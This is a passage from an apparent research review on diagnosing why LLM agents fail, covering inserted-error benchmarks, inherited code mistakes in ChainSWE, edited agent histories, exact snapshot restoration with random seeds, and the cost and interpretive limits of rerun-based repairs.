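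Shah has so far validated the method only on artificial models with known causes. Real failures don't come with a known cause, which is one reason other researchers create failures on purpose.

### Adding an error to a run that worked

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reverses the procedure. It starts with a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, inserts one error and lets the run continue. Keeping only the runs that then fail gives 12,326 trajectories from 26 benchmarks, each with a known point where the error was inserted. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already used inserted faults and reruns to label failures. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *Who&When Pro* criticizes *AgenTracer* for regenerating the whole run, because the part before the error can also change.

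Even with an exact replay, a run can fail after the inserted error for an unrelated reason. Suppose half of the inserted errors always cause a failure and the other half are harmless, but 10% of the runs with a harmless error fail anyway. The benchmark would then contain 5 wrongly labelled failures for every 50 correctly labelled ones. An evaluator could estimate how often this happens by continuing from the same point several times without inserting an error.

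Inserted errors may also differ from the ones agents make themselves. *Before the Fall* (2026) tested small local models on 120 tasks involving calendars, refunds, files and stock. It restarted failed runs from different points and compared the chance of failure from each point with the chance from the beginning, looking for the point where failure became much more likely.

| Type of failed run | Runs | Such a point found | Already likely to fail at the start | Unstable results |
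|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural failure | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Inserted disturbance | 50 | 7 | 20 | 23 |

The disturbances altered the agent's evidence, memory or arguments without directly breaking anything. The reruns located a turning point in about half of the natural failures but only 14% of the disturbed runs. The samples are small and come from older models, so they can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that results from inserted errors may not carry over to natural ones, as Xu and Gao also found with their simple classifier.

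When an agent is likely to fail a task from the start, there may be no single step worth blaming. Correcting one action might rescue a particular run, but the agent would probably fail again on another attempt.

### Inheriting earlier mistakes

An early mistake can harm later work either because the agent reads about it in its history or because the mistake changed the environment the agent works in. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) isolated the second effect in *ChainSWE*, using 100 chains of related software bugs, most of them three bugs long. In one condition, the evaluator applied the correct, human-written fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent started on the next. In another, the agent worked in a repository containing its own earlier fixes but began each bug with a new conversation.

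Success per bug fell from 58.9% with correct earlier fixes to 36.5% with inherited ones, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the context. The table shows GPT-5.5's results by position in the chain.

| Bug | Correct earlier fixes | Agent's own earlier fixes | Own fixes, conversation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.2% | 62.5% | 61.9% |
| Second | 70.4% | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| Third | 75.9% | 28.2% | 37.8% |

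GPT-5.5 did better on the later bugs when the earlier fixes were correct, so those bugs weren't harder in themselves. Keeping the conversation history helped GPT-5.5 somewhat, but the average over all models barely rose, to 36.9%, since remembering an earlier fix doesn't repair the code it broke.

In the simplest context setting, agents failed 663 times on second and third bugs. In 318 of these (48%), the same model fixed the same bug when the repository contained correct earlier fixes. Jin and colleagues attribute these 318 failures to the inherited code. That count is less certain than the drop in the averages, because a model may fix a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next under identical conditions.

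Where Jin and colleagues could trace the problem to a single file, the agent had usually changed too little earlier, with omissions outnumbering excessive changes by about nine to one. In one chain, the correct fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed. Deciding which files to change is planning, so this looks like a planning error that surfaced one bug later. Blaming the agent might be unfair, though, because some later tests depend on changes that nobody could have inferred from the earlier reports, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

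### Changing the agent's history

To test the other effect, an evaluator leaves the environment unchanged and edits only what the agent reads about its past. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of edit.

| Edit | What changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | The evaluator corrects past errors in the record | Whether those errors affect later steps |
| Provenance swap | The same words appear to come from another source | Whether it matters who wrote them |
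| Placebo history | Harmless text of the same length replaces the record | Whether length alone causes trouble |
| Injected error | An error, outdated value or summary appears where there was none | Whether it is enough to cause trouble |

Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiments corrected or injected errors in a model's history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments that instead changed the apparent source of a wrong claim. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared to come from their own thoughts. A developer whose agent persists in a mistake might therefore get further by relabelling the source of the mistaken text than by improving the agent's reasoning.

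But correcting an error in the agent's history may leave the history out of step with the world. If the calendar still holds a duplicate meeting, the rerun measures only how the record affects an agent working with a damaged calendar. To measure the full effect of creating the duplicate, the evaluator has to return to a point before the agent created it, or repair both the record and the calendar.

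### Restoring a run exactly

All these comparisons assume that the restored run matches the original at the moment of the change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states, restored them, and compared what followed with the original run.

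Every restored snapshot matched the original's *hash*, a short code that is computed from the saved data and changes if the data change. But the restored run diverged from the live one in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed.

The restored run differed from the live run because it drew different random numbers. A program draws these from a sequence determined by a starting value, the *seed*. The live run had already used part of the sequence, but the restored run began again at the start, so a tool call that had failed in the live run could succeed in the restored one. The hash didn't detect the difference because the snapshot didn't record the position in the sequence. When the researchers also saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched the live run.

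Two simpler checks would have missed the problem. The five copies of each snapshot matched in all 24 states because they all restarted from the same wrong position. The final grade never changed because the script retried each call until it worked. A real agent might give up or try another approach. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how often the divergence would change what such an agent does.

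The model's output can also vary between runs. On a commercial service, none of four repeated calls with the same input and seed gave the same output, whereas all 34 did on a server the researchers controlled. Shah says hosted models can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because rounding depends on how many requests the server processes together. An evaluator using a hosted model usually has to compare success rates over many runs, because no run can be repeated exactly.

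Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how closely restored runs match the original. They found no such measurement in DoVer, REFLECT, Who&When Pro, CausalFlow or Causal Agent Replay. The results of these studies may still be right, particularly where the environment has little randomness, but readers can't tell how much of an apparent effect came from an imperfect restart.

### The cost of reruns

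Testing every step takes a lot of computation. Suppose a failed run has 50 steps, and the evaluator continues from each one 20 times with a correction and 20 times without. That makes 2,000 continuations and about 51,000 steps, roughly a thousand times the length of the original run. Ma and colleagues needed far fewer runs because they had a model choose one suspect step per attempt, but this method can miss an error in a step the model doesn't choose.

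The harness also has to save and restore everything the agent depends on. Ma and colleagues report that adding this to two existing frameworks took considerable work. Some actions can't be undone. For example, an agent that sent the real auditors an invitation on every rerun would soon have sent hundreds. Shah therefore used simulated tools and left real tools with side effects outside the method's scope.

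### Why a repair doesn't identify the missing ability

A successful repair shows that a different action at that point would have helped, but not why the agent failed to take it, because fixing either the planning or the execution can often make the same run succeed.

In one of DoVer's inconclusive cases, for example, WebSurfer had to find a research paper linked at the bottom of an article. The edited instruction was to go straight to the bottom, but WebSurfer had no tool for that, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the link. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits to plans and instructions could solve this case and two other inconclusive ones.

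A different plan, such as searching for the paper by its title, might also have worked without the new tool. An evaluator who tried that plan first would have recorded a planning error, while one who added the tool first might have recorded an execution error. Even if both changes fixed the run, neither would show whether the orchestrator generally plans badly or WebSurfer generally executes badly.

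A repair can also help the agent with more than the part it replaces. Suppose the evaluator changes "update the meeting" to "type 15:00 into the start-time field, then press Save". This changes the plan, but it also spares the agent from remembering the hour and finding the right field. If the run then succeeds, better planning may have helped, or the detailed wording may have made up for weak execution.

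Letting the agent choose again comes closer to measuring an ability, because the evaluator supplies no part of the answer. The invented calendar agent found the right plan in only a few of its 20 new attempts but usually hit the Save button. But every attempt began from the same screen and history. If that history already contained several of the agent's mistakes, they might have made its next choice worse. The evaluator would need to repeat the test with clean histories and on other tasks. If an agent plans well from a clean start but badly after its own errors, a harness that clears up those errors may help it more than training in planning.
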